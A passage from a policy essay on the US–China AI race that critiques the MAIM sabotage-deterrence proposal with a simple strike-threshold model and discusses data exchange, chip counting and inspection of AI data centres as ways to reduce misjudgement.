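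The logic that pushes missile estimates upwards applies here with worse consequences. Let p be the probability that a rival project is a mortal threat, L the harm of ignoring a real threat and W the harm of attacking a harmless project. If an attack would certainly stop the project, striking seems worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × W, or p > W/(W + L).

A state that considers L nine times as bad as W will strike whenever it puts the chance that a rival's project is dangerous above 10 percent. Nine out of ten strikes made at that threshold would hit harmless projects, and an analyst who inflates a 6 percent estimate to 12 percent could start a war. Retaliation raises W, but a state that fears permanent domination may put L even higher.

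Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict. They reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, and that their proposal would reduce the danger through warnings, graduated steps, talks and verification. They are right that states might turn to sabotage without any doctrine. But a policy of preventive sabotage leaves analysts much less time to correct an overestimate than an ordinary arms race does, where the damage usually takes years and comes through budgets and factories.

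The clearest trigger for sabotage in the MAIM proposal is fully autonomous AI research. This is a sensible concern, but such research is very hard to detect from outside. Even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could stop a project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with vague limits, as it does for cyberattacks on power grids. Vague limits may well make a rival cautious, but they do not help a state decide whether the rival has crossed them.

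Threats of sabotage also change what a rival wants others to believe. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to impress the United States, but a laboratory that fears attack has reason to look slower than it is and to protect itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could slow both sides, but warns that if AI projects were well protected against covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against such protection when it would look like a drastic escalation, yet some of the same measures would keep criminals from stealing the models.

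### Data exchange and inspection for AI

Data exchange would reduce the error that drives the reaction model, and it would not have to eliminate it. With k = 0.9, forces shrink as long as both sides overestimate by less than 11 percent. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* says that past treaties between Moscow and the West made the security environment more predictable. It also says that they were fragile, noting that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the last of these treaties.

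Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful agreements are impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. Opposed aims do make cheating more tempting, but the Soviet Union and the United States also had opposed aims, and they agreed to inspections in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles once the security risk of admitting inspectors seemed mild, according to Coe and Vaynman. Agreement may therefore depend more on what inspectors would see than on how friendly the governments are.

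Inspectors at an AI data centre might see a company's models and training methods as well as its chips, and the same chips serve hospitals, armies and shops. Laboratories that redact METR's reports would be even more wary of inspectors from a rival government, whether they came to read code or to measure a model's perplexity.

Counting a rival's chips would expose fewer of its secrets than reading its code. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that today's largest data centres are also hard to hide, because they are huge and give off a lot of heat. In that respect they are a little like the warships of the 1920s. Governments could begin by exchanging lists of their large data centres and the number of chips in each, then partly check those lists against satellite images and purchase records. This could dispel rumours of enormous secret stocks of chips, though it would not reveal an undeclared site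 or what the chips were doing.

Models of technology races suggest that if a small lead would be decisive, proof that the two sides are close could make both less careful. This concern is weaker for American and Chinese AI, because each side can already test the other's released models and knows that the gap is probably months, not decades. Exchanging chip counts would add little. Exchanging exact test results for the best unreleased models might add much more, so governments should be slower to do it while the race looks close. They could share reports of accidents and ways to prevent them without revealing who is ahead.

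*The IAEA Solution* models another possibility, a pact in which the side that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader would need to detect a breach, so the inspection problem remains.

Any limit based on chips would also need frequent revision. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given result by three-quarters each year, a laboratory that stays within a fixed limit for two years can then do what would have taken sixteen times as much compute at the start. The two governments could therefore count each other's chips accurately and still badly misjudge each other's AI.
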